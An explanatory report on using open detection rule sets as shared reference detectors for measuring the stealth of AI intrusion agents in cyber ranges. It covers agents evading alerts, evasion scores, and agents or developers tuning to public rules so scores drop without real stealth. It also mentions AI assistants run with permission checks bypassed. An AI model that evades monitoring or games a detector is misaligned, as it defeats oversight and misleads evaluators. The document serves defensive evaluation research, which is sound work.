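# Open detection rule sets as shared reference detectors for AI intrusion tests

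## What is a reference detector, and why would AI intrusion tests need one?

A reference detector is a fixed, published intrusion detector that testers apply to every AI agent they test, so that readers can compare the agents' stealth. Governments, AI developers and security companies now run tests in which an AI model attacks a computer network, and some of them want to know whether anyone would have noticed the attack as well as whether it worked. Whether an attack is noticed depends on the detector as much as on the model.

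Four collections of detection rules that anyone can download are the natural candidates for a reference detector. Sigma is a community collection in a vendor-neutral format. Elastic and Splunk, which make software for searching logs, each publish rules for their own products. Emerging Threats Open is a free collection for Suricata, an open-source program that inspects network traffic.

### The attacker and the network it attacks

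An intrusion agent is an AI model that carries out a network attack in a test with little or no human help. Its tools are usually a command line and a set of programs. The model issues a command, reads the output and chooses the next command, repeating this until it reaches the goal or uses up its budget. Testers usually set that budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

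Early tests borrowed the "capture the flag" format from human hacking competitions, in which the agent connects to a vulnerable server and looks for a hidden string. Grading is easy because a program only has to compare strings. Ghanem (2025) described what the format leaves out in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on how the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, designs its tests. Most of the challenges run only on Linux servers, and their networks have at most a handful of machines, which can all reach one another. Challenges with good defensive monitoring are very hard to find, although Ghanem said that an agent's ability to avoid getting caught was probably the first thing he would want to check.

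Tests have therefore moved to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack and defence. AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines on four subnets. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the initial break-in. Ranges of this quality are scarce because, according to Ghanem, the people with the skills to build them are busy defending real networks. AISI chose to run full virtual machines on its own physical servers, partly because realistic network monitoring is difficult in the simpler container set-ups that most challenges use.

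### From activity to alert

Suppose an agent uses a stolen password to log in to a file server. The server records the login, and a network sensor records the connection. If the agent then starts a program, the server may record that too. Defenders call these records telemetry. A detection rule is a written condition on telemetry, such as "one administrator account logs in to more than ten machines within five minutes". When the condition holds, the software that runs the rule produces an alert.

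An alert is only a record and does not imply that a person saw it, believed it or acted on it. The absence of an alert is just as easy to misread, because a rule can match only what some machine has logged. If nobody switched on the log of program starts, the rules that depend on that log produce no alerts, whatever the agent does.

Three kinds of system do most of the detecting in an ordinary organisation:

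- A SIEM (security information and event management system) gathers logs from many machines in one place and runs rules over them. Elastic and Splunk both sell one, and converters translate Sigma rules for these and other products.
- An EDR (endpoint detection and response) product sits on each machine, records activity there, detects attacks and may block them without waiting for a human.
- A network intrusion detection system reads traffic as it passes and compares it with rules. Suricata is one.

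Behind these systems, larger organisations have a security operations centre, or SOC: the staff who read alerts, decide which ones matter and respond.

Defenders use ATT&CK to describe what an alert is about. ATT&CK is a public catalogue, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, that lists attackers' goals, called tactics, and the ways of reaching them, called techniques. For example, logging in over a remote-access service is a technique for the tactic of moving from one machine to the next. Rule authors commonly label a rule with the technique they wrote it to catch, which gives different rule sets a shared vocabulary. But a label records only what the author intended, and the rule may miss most of the ways an attacker can carry out the technique.

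### Two alerts or thirty

In a hypothetical example, two laboratories receive the same recording of every log and packet from six hours on a busy office network, during which an agent carried out one attack. Laboratory A runs the recording through its detectors and gets 2 alerts. Laboratory B runs it through its own and gets 30. A reports that the agent was stealthy and B reports that it was noisy, although both analyzed the same attack.

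Two reasonable detector setups could produce this difference. A's detectors might read only network traffic, with every rule that the vendor marks as low severity switched off. B's might also read login and program logs, keep all their rules on, and count a new alert each time the same rule matches.

The raw counts are also misleading because they include alerts that ordinary activity would trigger. Suppose each laboratory also runs its rules over six hours of ordinary office work with no attack. A gets no alerts and B gets 26. Testers call this count the benign baseline. Subtracting it leaves roughly 2 alerts attributable to the attack at A and 4 at B, which reduces the gap from fifteenfold to twofold.

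In practice, each laboratory tests a different agent. If A publishes "2 alerts" for its agent and B publishes "12 alerts" for its own, nobody can rank the two, because B's agent might have raised no alerts on A's detectors. Calling an agent stealthy is meaningless unless the tester names the detector, and two agents can be compared for stealth only if both were tested against the same detector.

### What the ranges have lacked

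For most of 2026, the best-known public results came from tests with no detector. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* warned that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would trigger security alerts. AISI therefore could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* described the networks in its ranges as "undefended" and promised to add active defences. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* again listed active defenders, defensive tooling and alert penalties as missing from its ranges.

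Missing tooling and missing penalties are separate problems. Without detection tooling, a test leaves no record of what a defender would have seen, and if detection carries no penalty, the agent has no reason to avoid it. A laboratory that kept full logs of an old run could fix the first problem today by running detection rules over them. The results would be useful, but they would show how detectable the agent was when nobody had asked it to avoid detection, not how well it could do so if asked.

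AISI has since added some detection. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports results from a harder range. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than "The Last Ones", and its builders did not deliberately plant a route to compromise. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), those controls include automated endpoint protection, but the range had no SOC and no incident response by humans or AI. The endpoint software could therefore hinder the agent, but nobody was monitoring the range or responding to the intrusion.

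Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra still succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and a configuration error let them begin closer to the protected systems than AISI had intended. That error would also affect a count of alerts, since an agent that starts further in skips steps that might have raised some.

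These successes reveal very little about stealth. They show that the endpoint protection did not stop the agents, but not how many alerts a SIEM would have raised or how soon. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre is quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* as warning that the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team. AISI itself noted, in a passage that Mathur reproduced, that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace any detection or security team" at work on the network.

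Zero Energy also provides a less obvious reason to measure stealth. In April AISI had warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish the most capable models. By December two models had a perfect record on its hardest range, so their success rates no longer distinguished them. They still differed in time and cost. Help Net Security reported a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for a GPT-6.2 Astra run, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The amount of detectable activity each model generated would be another point of comparison, and probably a more useful one for a defender.

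Other evaluators handle detection in different ways. The security company Irregular scores evasion as a separate category. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average evasion success rate of 52% for that model, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On vulnerability research and exploitation, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85%. These results may mean that models are getting better at breaking in but not at hiding. However, an evasion score depends on the detector as well as the agent, and an agent that scores 52% against one detector might score 10% or 90% against another. Scores from different laboratories therefore can't be compared without knowing what each agent was up against. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) puts AI defenders into the range to oppose the AI attackers. This is closer to a real contest, but it adds a second variable, because a better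 defending model makes the same attacker look worse.

### Five properties

A reference detector would be a set of rules, with a stated version and settings, that every laboratory runs over the telemetry from every test. It has to be the same everywhere, but it does not have to be the best detector available. It should therefore be open to inspection, possible to freeze, cheap to run, broad enough to be useful and hard to game.

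Inspection comes first because a count of alerts is worth little if nobody can examine the rules that produced it. If an agent triggers three alerts, a reader should be able to find the three rules, read their conditions and judge whether a competent defender would have cared. Open rule sets allow this, whereas closed commercial products often don't show the logic behind their alerts.

Freezing a detector lets one laboratory run next year the same detector that another ran this year. The maintainers of the public rule sets add, change and retire rules all the time, but they keep the old versions, so a tester can name one and return to it. Testers call such a frozen version, together with its settings, a snapshot. Commercial products are harder to freeze because a vendor may change their behaviour remotely, even in the middle of a test. The open rule sets look strong on this point, but a snapshot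 fixes only the rules and their settings, not the logs that the rules read. Two laboratories with identical rules but different logging can still end up with 2 alerts at one and 30 at the other.

Rules are easier to justify on cost. Testers repeat each run many times, and a dozen runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median length take about 185 hours in total. Human analysts watching for that long would cost far more than the model, which cost $168 a run. They would also tire and remember the previous attack. Testers can apply rules to saved logs as often as they like after the agent has finished. Someone still has to set up the logging and the software that runs the rules, but a laboratory does most of that work only once.

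There is serious doubt about whether the four rule sets are broad enough. If a detector covers only a few of the things that intruders do, an agent can trigger zero alerts without any stealth. The rule sets together hold many thousands of rules for Windows, Linux, cloud services and network traffic, but the number of rules does not measure coverage. Many rules describe the known tools and habits of human attackers, and the agents in Zero Energy went beyond those. Help Net Security reported that they built or repaired their own tools and devised new techniques when they met an obstacle, so a rule that looks for traces of a familiar tool may have nothing to match.

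The last property is in tension with the first. A detector is hard to game if an agent can lower its score only by becoming harder to detect in general. But anyone can read a public rule, including an agent's developers, and the agent's underlying model may well have seen the rules in its training data. Capture-the-flag tests have the same problem. Ghanem observed that the solutions to public challenges are in effect leaked, because competitors like to write them up. AISI commissioned its own private challenges but still found the public ones useful, because hundreds of human players had provided a free baseline for comparison. Public detection rules likewise let everyone compare results, but they also let anyone prepare an agent for the test. One safeguard is to run held-out rules, which neither the agent nor its developers can have seen, over the same telemetry. If a newer version of the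 agent raises fewer alerts on the public rules but just as many on the held-out ones, it has probably adapted to the public rules without becoming any harder to detect.

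## How do the four rule sets turn activity into alerts?

The Sigma, Elastic and Splunk rules mostly search logs, while the Emerging Threats Open rules search network traffic. The sets also differ in how they group matches, rate them and test new rules. One action by an intruder can therefore produce three alerts from one set, one from another and none from a third. Intruders clear the Windows event log to destroy evidence, and this well-known case shows most of these differences.

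### A Sigma rule, field by field

Florian Roth, a detection engineer, and Thomas Patzke, a developer of open-source security tools, introduced Sigma in 2017, according to the log-management company Graylog. Sigma is both a text format for rules and the main public collection of rules in that format, which the SigmaHQ project maintains. Roth's rule *Security Eventlog Cleared* (2017) is short enough to quote almost in full.

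| Field | Content | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Log source | Product `windows`, service `security` | Restricts the rule to the Windows Security log |
| `selection_517` | Event 517 from the provider `Security` | Matches the record that old versions of Windows write when somebody clears the log |
| `selection_1102` | Event 1102 from the provider `Microsoft-Windows-Eventlog` | Matches the equivalent record in current versions |
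| Condition | `1 of selection_*` | Requires at least one of the selections to match |
| Level | `high` | Tells the analyst how urgent the alert is |
| Status | `test` | Tells the user how mature the rule is |
| Tags | `attack.defense-impairment`, `attack.t1685.005`, `car.2016-04-002` | Link the rule to MITRE's catalogues |
| False positives | Installing log collectors, preparing new machines | Warns of innocent causes |

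The log source determines which records the rule applies to. Nextron Systems' *Demystifying SIGMA Log Sources* (2023) explains that Sigma authors keep as close as possible to the original logs. Roth therefore used Windows' own field names. Some rules also have a "definition" under the log source. It describes any logging settings that an administrator has to change first, according to code comments on the software documentation site Docs.rs. Roth's rule needs no definition because Windows records the clearing of the Security log whatever its audit settings.

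Every line in a selection has to match. The rule requires both event number 1102 and the right provider, the component that wrote the record, because other software may use the same number for something else. The condition then combines the selections using "and", "or" and "not". Rule writers commonly use "not" to exclude a known harmless case.

Sigma has five levels, from informational to critical. According to the definitions on Docs.rs, a match at the "high" level should trigger an alert and a prompt review, while rule authors should reserve "critical" for matches that almost certainly indicate an incident. A level therefore combines how serious the event would be with how sure the rule's author is that it is an attack.

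A rule's status partly reflects how long the rule has lasted without trouble, because SigmaHQ promotes older experimental rules to "test" in batches. The labels "stable", "test" and "experimental" therefore don't necessarily mark stages of a formal trial. Roth's rule still has the status "test" after more than nine years.

One of the three tags names an ATT&CK tactic, another names a technique, and the third, which begins with "car", refers to MITRE's separate catalogue of detection ideas.

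The listed false positives matter more in a cyber range than in most offices because range builders often install log collectors and prepare new machines, and some rebuild the whole network before each run. Installing a collector or preparing a machine could trigger this rule before the intrusion agent issues any commands.

### From the Windows log to the alert

Detection Wiki, a reference site for security logs, gives a sample of event 1102, which Windows records when someone clears the Security log. In the sample, somebody using the Administrator account cleared the log on a computer called WinDevEval on 25 October 2023. Windows wrote the record into the newly emptied log, with the time, the computer, the account and the number of the process that made the request. It assigned the record level 4, the level for ordinary information, and nothing in the record marks the event as suspicious.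 Only the detection rule classes it that way.

A log forwarder on the machine copies the record to the SIEM. The SIEM should already have copies of earlier records, and clearing the machine's log does not remove them.

The SIEM then stores the record in its own database format. Velociraptor (2023), the project behind an open-source forensic tool, explains that each product has its own format and renames some of the original fields. A converter therefore has to translate Roth's rule into the product's query language and field names. When the SIEM runs the translated query, the event number and provider match `selection_1102`, so the rule's condition holds and the SIEM stores an alert. The alert normally combines the rule's title, level and tags with the computer and account from the event.

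Testers can also apply Sigma rules without a SIEM. RSigma's *Core Concepts* describes a program that can run the entire SigmaHQ collection unmodified, and several other free tools apply Sigma rules directly to saved Windows logs.

Clearing a log once may raise more than one alert. frack113's *Find sigma rule* pairs small scripted attacks with the Sigma rules that apply to them. For a script that clears logs through PowerShell, Windows' built-in command language, it lists three rules that each check a different record of the same action: Roth's rule, one for the start of a suspicious process, and one for a record in the System log.

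SigmaHQ limits some of this duplication with filters. Roth's *Eventlog Cleared*, a medium-level companion rule, matches event 104, which Windows writes when someone clears a log other than the Security log. Its filter excludes six named logs, including the System log and the main PowerShell logs, and the filter's name indicates that another rule already covers them. A tester's alert count therefore depends on how well the maintainers keep rules from overlapping.

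### How SigmaHQ sorts and checks its rules

SigmaHQ advertises more than 3,000 rules, the work of hundreds of contributors. Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026), in *Sigma-Hunter*, give a more exact figure. They copied the repository to train a language model to write rules, and after discarding malformed files they had 3,635:

- 3,072 were generic rules, which describe a behaviour whoever the attacker is.
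- 433 were emerging-threat rules, which target a particular campaign, vulnerability or piece of malware. They have no connection with Emerging Threats Open, despite the name.
- 130 were threat-hunting rules, which are broad searches that give an analyst somewhere to start.

A single incident can add several rules to the total. SigmaHQ's *Release r2026-04-01* (2026) added at least seven for a compromise of the JavaScript package Axios, partly because Windows, Linux and macOS needed separate rules.

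Few users run every Sigma rule. SigmaHQ sorts the rules into downloadable packages by status and level. The "Core" package includes only rules with the status "test" or "stable" and the level "high" or "critical". "Core+" adds the medium level, and "Core++" also adds experimental rules. Even "All rules" leaves out the low and informational levels, as well as the hunting rules, which SigmaHQ says should not be used for alerting. *Security Eventlog Cleared* qualifies for Core, but *Eventlog Cleared* does not because its level is medium. SigmaHQ's *Releases* recommends Core to newcomers. A laboratory that follows this advice will have a much smaller detector than one that downloads the whole repository, though both could truthfully report that they used Sigma.

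Other detection engineers review each proposed rule, and SigmaHQ runs automatic checks on it. According to Grafana Labs' *How to validate Sigma rules with GitHub Actions for improved security monitoring* (2024), the company wrote one of these checks, a script that compares each rule file with the official description of the format, and later donated it to SigmaHQ. Another check examines the log source.

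A format check can't establish that a rule detects anything. When Davaslioglu and Kompella scored rules written by language models, several models had produced well-formed files with weak detection logic. Human authors make subtler mistakes that a format check would also miss. In *Merge PR #5708 from @nasbench*, Bencherchali fixed two rules for known malware and attacker groups because the rules didn't account for the extra spaces that appear when a SIEM collects Windows logs in a non-XML format.

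SigmaHQ's most useful automatic test, "goodlog", checks for false alarms. Whenever somebody changes a rule, the test runs the rules over recordings of ordinary Windows activity and compares any matches with a list of known false positives. This resembles the benign baseline that a stealth test needs, but it is small and cannot test rules for Linux or cloud services. A pass shows that a rule raised no unexpected alerts on harmless logs, but it doesn't show that the rule would catch the attack it targets.

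### Elastic: schedules, sequences and risk scores

Elastic's staff write most of the rules for the company's own SIEM, with some help from outside contributors. The rules search Windows, Linux and macOS logs, cloud service records and some network data. *Windows Event Logs Cleared* (Cristaldi, 2020) is the counterpart to Roth's rule, and Elastic updated it in May 2026.

An Elastic rule is a text file that holds a query in one of Elastic's own languages and the settings for running it. Cristaldi's query matches a record if the machine runs Windows, the log is the Security or System log, and the action is "audit-log-cleared" or "Log clear". The query does not include event number 1102 because Elastic's collection software has already translated the number into a named action. The rule relies on that translation, so if a laboratory loads its logs into Elastic another way, the 1102 record may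 be in the database without matching the rule.

According to Elastic's documentation for Cristaldi's *Windows Event Logs Cleared* rule, the SIEM runs the query every 5 minutes over the previous 9 minutes of records. The 4-minute overlap catches records that arrive late. A simple query rule like this one raises an alert for each matching record, up to 100 per run, so an agent that cleared the log on 20 machines would cause about 20 alerts.

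Other Elastic rules need several events in a particular order. For example, a rule can require that a new program appears on a machine and then connects to the internet within a minute. When the first event occurs, the SIEM holds it as a partial match. If the connection follows in time on the same machine, the SIEM raises an alert. Otherwise, it drops the partial match. One Elastic rule for Amazon's cloud matches when somebody changes the start-up data of a virtual machine, stops that machine and then starts it again, which could make it run a malicious script with full privileges. Each step is routine administration, so a rule that matched only one of them would raise many false alarms. A sequence rule can avoid many of these, but it fails to match if the telemetry is missing any of the events.

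"New terms" rules match when a value appears for the first time within a set period, such as the first time a user reads a particular stored secret. *AWS New Terms History Window Reduction* (Isai, 2025) shortened that period in December 2025 for rules that looked back 14 days or ran slowly. It also removed an exclusion that Isai considered too easy to bypass. Rules of this type suit an office with weeks of history better than a newly built cyber range, where almost everything is happening for the first time.

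Each Elastic rule has a severity, from low to critical, and a risk score from 0 to 100. By convention, the four severities correspond to scores of 21, 47, 73 and 99. Cristaldi's rule has low severity and a risk score of 21, although according to its guidance for analysts, the activity is unlikely to happen legitimately.

*How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, by Virkud, Inam and colleagues, gives the best published count of Elastic's rules, which was 473 in October 2022. The count leaves out rules without an ATT&CK label and those that Elastic had retired or was still developing. The set has since grown to well over a thousand. Elastic distributes it in frequent numbered packages and had reached *Update v8.19.27* by August 2026. That update lists a version number for each rule, and its new rules include one for AI command-line assistants started with their permission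 checks bypassed.

Before Elastic accepts a change, automatic tests check that the file is complete, that the query is valid and that its fields exist in Elastic's data schemas. The last check catches rules that refer to a field no log could fill. But Elastic does not publish a recorded attack with each rule, so outsiders can't easily confirm that a rule works.

### Splunk: detection types, accumulated risk and recorded attacks

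Splunk's threat research team produces the company's security content. Virkud and colleagues counted 911 rules in the collection in October 2022, using the same method that gave 473 for Elastic, and it has grown considerably since. Like Elastic's, it covers the main operating systems and several cloud services. The team revised detections for Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds as recently as May 2026.

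Splunk's *Windows Event Log Cleared* is a single search for event 1102 in the Security log or event 104 in the System log. SigmaHQ uses at least two rules to cover the same events. The Splunk search groups matching records by machine, affected object and event number, and counts the records in each group. If an agent cleared the Security log on one machine five times within an hour, Splunk would normally return one result with a count of five, while Elastic would raise five alerts.

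The two products also differ in speed. By default, Splunk runs this search every hour on the hour, covering the period from 70 to 10 minutes earlier, so an alert appears 10 to 70 minutes after the event. Elastic's query runs every 5 minutes. A test that measured how long each rule took to detect the agent could find a gap of an hour between two rules that match the same record.

Splunk also ships the detection switched off. A laboratory that installs the content without switching this rule on will get no alerts from it, and might wrongly conclude that the agent evaded detection. Elastic's users also have to switch on most of its rules.

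A detection's type determines what happens after a match. *Windows Event Log Cleared* is a "TTP" (tactics, techniques and procedures) detection, which Splunk uses for behaviour it considers likely to be malicious. A match creates a risk event and a "notable", which is an alert in the analysts' queue. An "anomaly" detection covers unusual but often innocent behaviour and creates only a risk event. "Hunting" detections are searches for an analyst to run by hand, and "correlation" detections combine the results of others.

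Risk events are the basis of what Splunk calls risk-based alerting. Each one adds points to a user or a machine. The author of a detection chooses an impact and a confidence, both out of 100, and Splunk calculates:

risk score = impact × confidence / 100

For the cleared log, the impact is 70 and the confidence is 100, so the score is 70. One of Splunk's standard correlation rules raises a notable when the total score for a user or machine passes 100 within 24 hours. Suppose an intruder first triggers two anomaly detections worth 20 points each on one server, neither of which appears in the analysts' queue. When the intruder then clears that server's log, Splunk raises one notable for the clearing itself and a second because the total has reached 110. This method can expose an intruder whose individual actions all look minor. It also means that "the number of alerts" in a Splunk test could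 mean either the number of notables or the number of risk events, which are quite different.

Sigma, Splunk and Elastic differ widely on how serious a cleared log is. Sigma's rule has the second-highest of five levels, Splunk's scores 70 out of 100, and Elastic's scores 21 out of 100 and has the lowest of four severities. The ratings differ partly because they measure different things. Virkud and colleagues define severity as the damage an attack could do, confidence as the likelihood that an alert indicates an attack, and risk as a combination of the two. They found an explicit confidence score in Splunk's rules but no indication of confidence in Elastic's. A tester who counts only "high" alerts would therefore include the cleared log when using Sigma and ignore it when using Elastic.

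Splunk has the strongest public evidence that its rules work. It publishes recordings of attacks, and its automatic tests replay a recording into Splunk to check that the matching detection produces a result. Anyone can repeat the test with Splunk's replay script. *Windows Event Log Cleared* passes, although the recording on its page comes from the Security log, so the test appears to check the part of the search for event 1102 but not the part for event 104. Splunk's tests also don't measure how often a rule would match harmless activity. SigmaHQ's goodlog test, by contrast, checks only harmless logs.

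### Emerging Threats Open: signatures for network traffic

SigmaHQ describes Sigma as doing for log files what Snort does for network traffic. Snort is an older intrusion detection program, and Suricata's rule language grew out of Snort's. The security company Proofpoint maintains the Emerging Threats rules for both programs, with community contributions, and publishes updates on most working days. The free set contains tens of thousands of rules, usually called signatures. Proofpoint disables a sizeable minority of them by default, mainly because they are old, slow or noisy.

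A signature has a header followed by options in brackets. The header specifies what Suricata should do on a match and the protocol, addresses, ports and direction of the traffic the signature applies to. The options specify what the traffic has to contain, such as a certain string in the URL of a web request. They also include a message for the alert, an identifying number and a revision number.

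Suricata groups packets into connections and reassembles their data in order, so a signature can match text split across packets. A signature can also mark a connection for later signatures to check. For example, one signature might match a request for a file from an unfamiliar kind of server and mark the connection without raising an alert. A second signature might then raise an alert if a Windows program comes back, but only on a marked connection. Elastic's sequence rules apply similar logic to log records. They can link events hours apart, whereas Suricata's marks usually last only as long as the connection.

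Thresholds let a rule's author base alerts on the number of matches. A signature for password guessing might raise an alert only after ten failed attempts from one address within a minute, and then at most once a minute however long the guessing continues. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of how much traffic the agent sent.

Each signature gets a severity from its class, such as "trojan activity". Each class has a priority number, with 1 the most serious, whereas higher numbers are more serious in Elastic's and Splunk's risk scores. Many signatures also have newer labels for severity and confidence, which Proofpoint assigns individually.

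Proofpoint sells a larger set, ET Pro, by subscription. It contains everything in Emerging Threats Open plus many more signatures, especially for current malware and the servers that control it. Only the free set can serve as a reference detector that every laboratory and reader can inspect. Alert messages from the free set begin with "ET" and those from the paid additions begin with "ETPRO", so readers can easily tell them apart. If a published stealth result includes any ETPRO alerts, a laboratory without a subscription cannot reproduce it.

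Proofpoint tests its signatures before releasing them but does not publish the traffic recordings behind each one. A reader can inspect each signature's condition, as with the other three sets, but has to find or create suitable traffic to see it work.

An intruder who uses a session on a machine to clear its log would probably not trigger an Emerging Threats signature, because the clearing happens inside the computer and the traffic carrying the command is often encrypted. Suricata is more likely to detect the intruder's network scans, unencrypted downloads and connections to known malicious servers. It also needs no software on the machines, so it can observe traffic from a printer or an industrial controller that sends no logs to a SIEM.

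### Which sets overlap and which complement each other

| Rule set | Telemetry | Platforms | Severity marking | Release testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma | Logs from machines, cloud services and applications; some network logs | Windows, Linux, macOS, cloud, network devices | Five levels, plus a status for maturity | Peer review, format checks, and a run over harmless Windows logs |
| Elastic | Logs in Elastic's data format; some network records | Windows, Linux, macOS, cloud | Four severities and a risk score from 0 to 100 | Checks on file, query and field names |
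| Splunk | Any logs in Splunk that have the right fields | Windows, Linux, macOS, cloud | Detection type, and a risk score from impact and confidence | Format checks and replays of recorded attacks |
| Emerging Threats Open | Network traffic | Any device whose traffic passes the sensor | Class priority from 1 downwards, often with severity and confidence labels | Proofpoint's internal tests |

Elastic and Splunk overlap the most. Both companies write for customers with Windows machines and cloud accounts, and both have a rule for nearly every well-known Windows attack technique. Sigma overlaps heavily with each of them in the same areas. Running a second of these three sets over the same recording will mostly raise more alerts about actions the first set already caught. The duplicates still have some value as a check, because when two rules for the same action disagree, the cause is often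 a missing log or a misnamed field.

Emerging Threats Open complements the three log-based sets because it inspects the traffic itself. The log-based sets include some network rules. Virkud and colleagues reproduce one from Elastic that detects email traffic on port 26, a non-standard port that one malware family uses. But such a rule checks a summary of the connection, such as its port and protocol, while a Suricata signature can also examine any unencrypted content.

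Sigma and Emerging Threats Open are the easiest complementary pair for a laboratory to run. Together they cover machines and network traffic, and free programs can apply them to saved recordings, so the laboratory doesn't need a commercial SIEM. A laboratory that doesn't use Splunk's rules can still replay Splunk's recorded attacks before the first agent starts, to check that its logging and Sigma rules work.

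A laboratory should not simply add up the alerts from whichever sets it chooses. If it runs all four, clearing one log could count three times or more, while downloading a malicious program over an unencrypted connection might count only once.

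## How many attack techniques do the rule sets claim to cover, and do their labels agree?

In October 2022, Sigma had at least one rule for 79% of the attack techniques in ATT&CK, Splunk for 52% and Elastic for 48%. These percentages are based only on the labels that rule authors attach to their own rules, and authors at different organisations often label the same behaviour differently. Security vendors advertise such percentages as "coverage", but the figures don't measure the share of an agent's activity that a rule set could catch.

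### What coverage counts

ATT&CK divides many techniques into narrower sub-techniques. For example, copying passwords from the operating system is a technique, and reading them from the memory of the Windows login process is one of its sub-techniques. Procedures are the level below these, and describe the specific things known attackers have done. A detection rule works at the level of procedures, because its condition has to refer to something that appears in a log, such as a program's name and settings.

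A rule's label is usually a technique. According to Virkud and colleagues, security analysts typically choose it by hand, using their own judgement. Most rules have one technique label, but 15.5% of the commercial rules in their study had more. One Splunk rule with six labels matches when any of five Windows system programs starts PowerShell, and the right label depends on which program started it.

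Coverage is a fraction:

coverage = techniques with at least one labelled rule / all techniques in ATT&CK

A technique counts as covered if at least one rule carries its label. One narrow rule therefore raises a technique's coverage as much as a hundred good ones, and the Splunk rule with six labels could add 3 percentage points by itself. MITRE's own guidelines advise users not to consider a technique finished once they have covered it, because attackers can carry it out in many ways. Measuring how many of those ways the rules catch requires recorded attacks.

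### The count of October 2022

Virkud and colleagues presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, but they had copied the rules in October 2022. They compared the rule sets with version 11 of ATT&CK, which had 14 tactics and 191 techniques. Besides Sigma, Elastic and Splunk, they examined Carbon Black, a commercial EDR product whose rules only customers can see.

| Rule set | Labelled rules | Techniques covered | Coverage | Coverage by high-rated rules only |
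|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma | 2,195 | 151 | 79% | 62% (by level) |
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 | 55% | 46% (by severity) |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 | 52% | 25% (by risk) |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 | 48% | 26% (by risk) |

Sigma's lead is partly due to how the researchers counted. They removed retired and unfinished rules from the three commercial sets but not from Sigma. Sigma also had more than twice as many labelled rules as any other set.

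The last column excludes rules rated low or medium, which analysts are less likely to act on. This halves coverage for Splunk and Elastic. Some of the excluded rules would make poor alerts. For example, one Splunk rule matches any use of curl or wget, two standard download programs, and its author gave it a confidence of 10 and a risk score of 1, both out of 100. On a Linux machine, an intrusion agent and the administrators would probably both trigger it often.

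Unreliable rules explain only a small part of the drop, though. When Virkud and colleagues kept all high-confidence Splunk rules, whatever their risk score, coverage was still 46%. Most of the techniques lost under the risk filter therefore had a high-confidence rule, but for behaviour that does limited damage by itself. Much of an agent's network exploration fits that description, so a tester who keeps only high-risk rules may discard the best evidence of it. Sigma users face a similar choice, since SigmaHQ's Core package, which includes only rules rated high or critical, would have covered at most 62% of techniques at the time.

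The sets concentrate on the same techniques. The researchers ranked techniques by their share of each set's rules and compared the rankings using Spearman's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The coefficient was between 0.63 and 0.79 for every pair of sets. A technique with few rules in one set is therefore likely to have few in the others too.

Coverage also varied by tactic, which matters for ranges such as "The Last Ones", where the agent starts inside the network. At least one commercial set covered 12 of the 13 techniques for gaining higher privileges, but only 5 of the 9 for moving between machines and 4 of the 9 for taking data out of the network. Adding Sigma raised the last two counts to 7 and 6.

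Laboratories can repeat most of these counts because Virkud and colleagues published their code and their copies of the Sigma, Elastic and Splunk rules.

### Why 53 techniques had no commercial rule

Fifty-three of the 191 techniques had no rule in any of the three commercial sets. To find out why, three of the researchers read MITRE's description and detection advice for each one. They coded the likely reasons independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed. They gave some techniques more than one reason.

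| Likely reason | Techniques | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection would be ineffective | 21 | Malware that runs only if it finds itself on the intended target |
| The target is not an ordinary computer on the network | 13 | Taking over outside servers to use in an attack |
| Detection depends on the customer's own applications | 9 | Stealing an application's access token |
| MITRE's advice on detection is too vague | 9 | Collecting data from a configuration repository |
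| The activity happens on other organisations' systems | 8 | Researching a company on social media |
| Detection requires tracing a chain of events | 4 | Changing a company's cloud computing set-up |
| The activity involves hardware or firmware | 3 | Plugging in a rogue device |
| The activity involves removable media | 3 | Copying files from a USB drive |
| The activity depends on human behaviour | 1 | Tricking people into revealing information |
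| Unknown | 2 | Reading a browser's saved information |

MITRE had warned that detection would work badly for 14 of the 21 techniques in the first row. The researchers judged the same of the other seven. One of those seven is searching the victim's own website, where an attacker looks much like any other visitor.

Most of these gaps are sensible. To cover every technique, a vendor would have to add rules that raise many false alarms. But the gaps are a problem for a stealth test, because an agent that uses an uncovered technique may trigger no alert, however clumsily it does so.

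### MITRE's count of January 2024

MITRE's *Analytic Coverage Comparison* (2024) counts the Sigma, Elastic and Splunk rules for each technique and sub-technique as of 8 January 2024. It gives no percentages, so those here are calculated from its counts, treating a technique as covered if it or any of its sub-techniques has a rule. Excluding techniques that MITRE had retired, there are 191 in the table, the same number as in ATT&CK version 11. Sigma had rules for 152 of them (80%), Splunk for 119 (62%) and Elastic for 117 (61%).

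Sigma's coverage had hardly changed since October 2022, while Splunk's had risen by about 10 percentage points and Elastic's by about 13. Some of that gain may come from the method, because Virkud and colleagues removed retired or unfinished rules and MITRE does not mention doing so. But at least one old gap had apparently closed. Elastic now had three rules for detecting the theft of an application's access token, a technique the researchers had considered too dependent on each customer's software.

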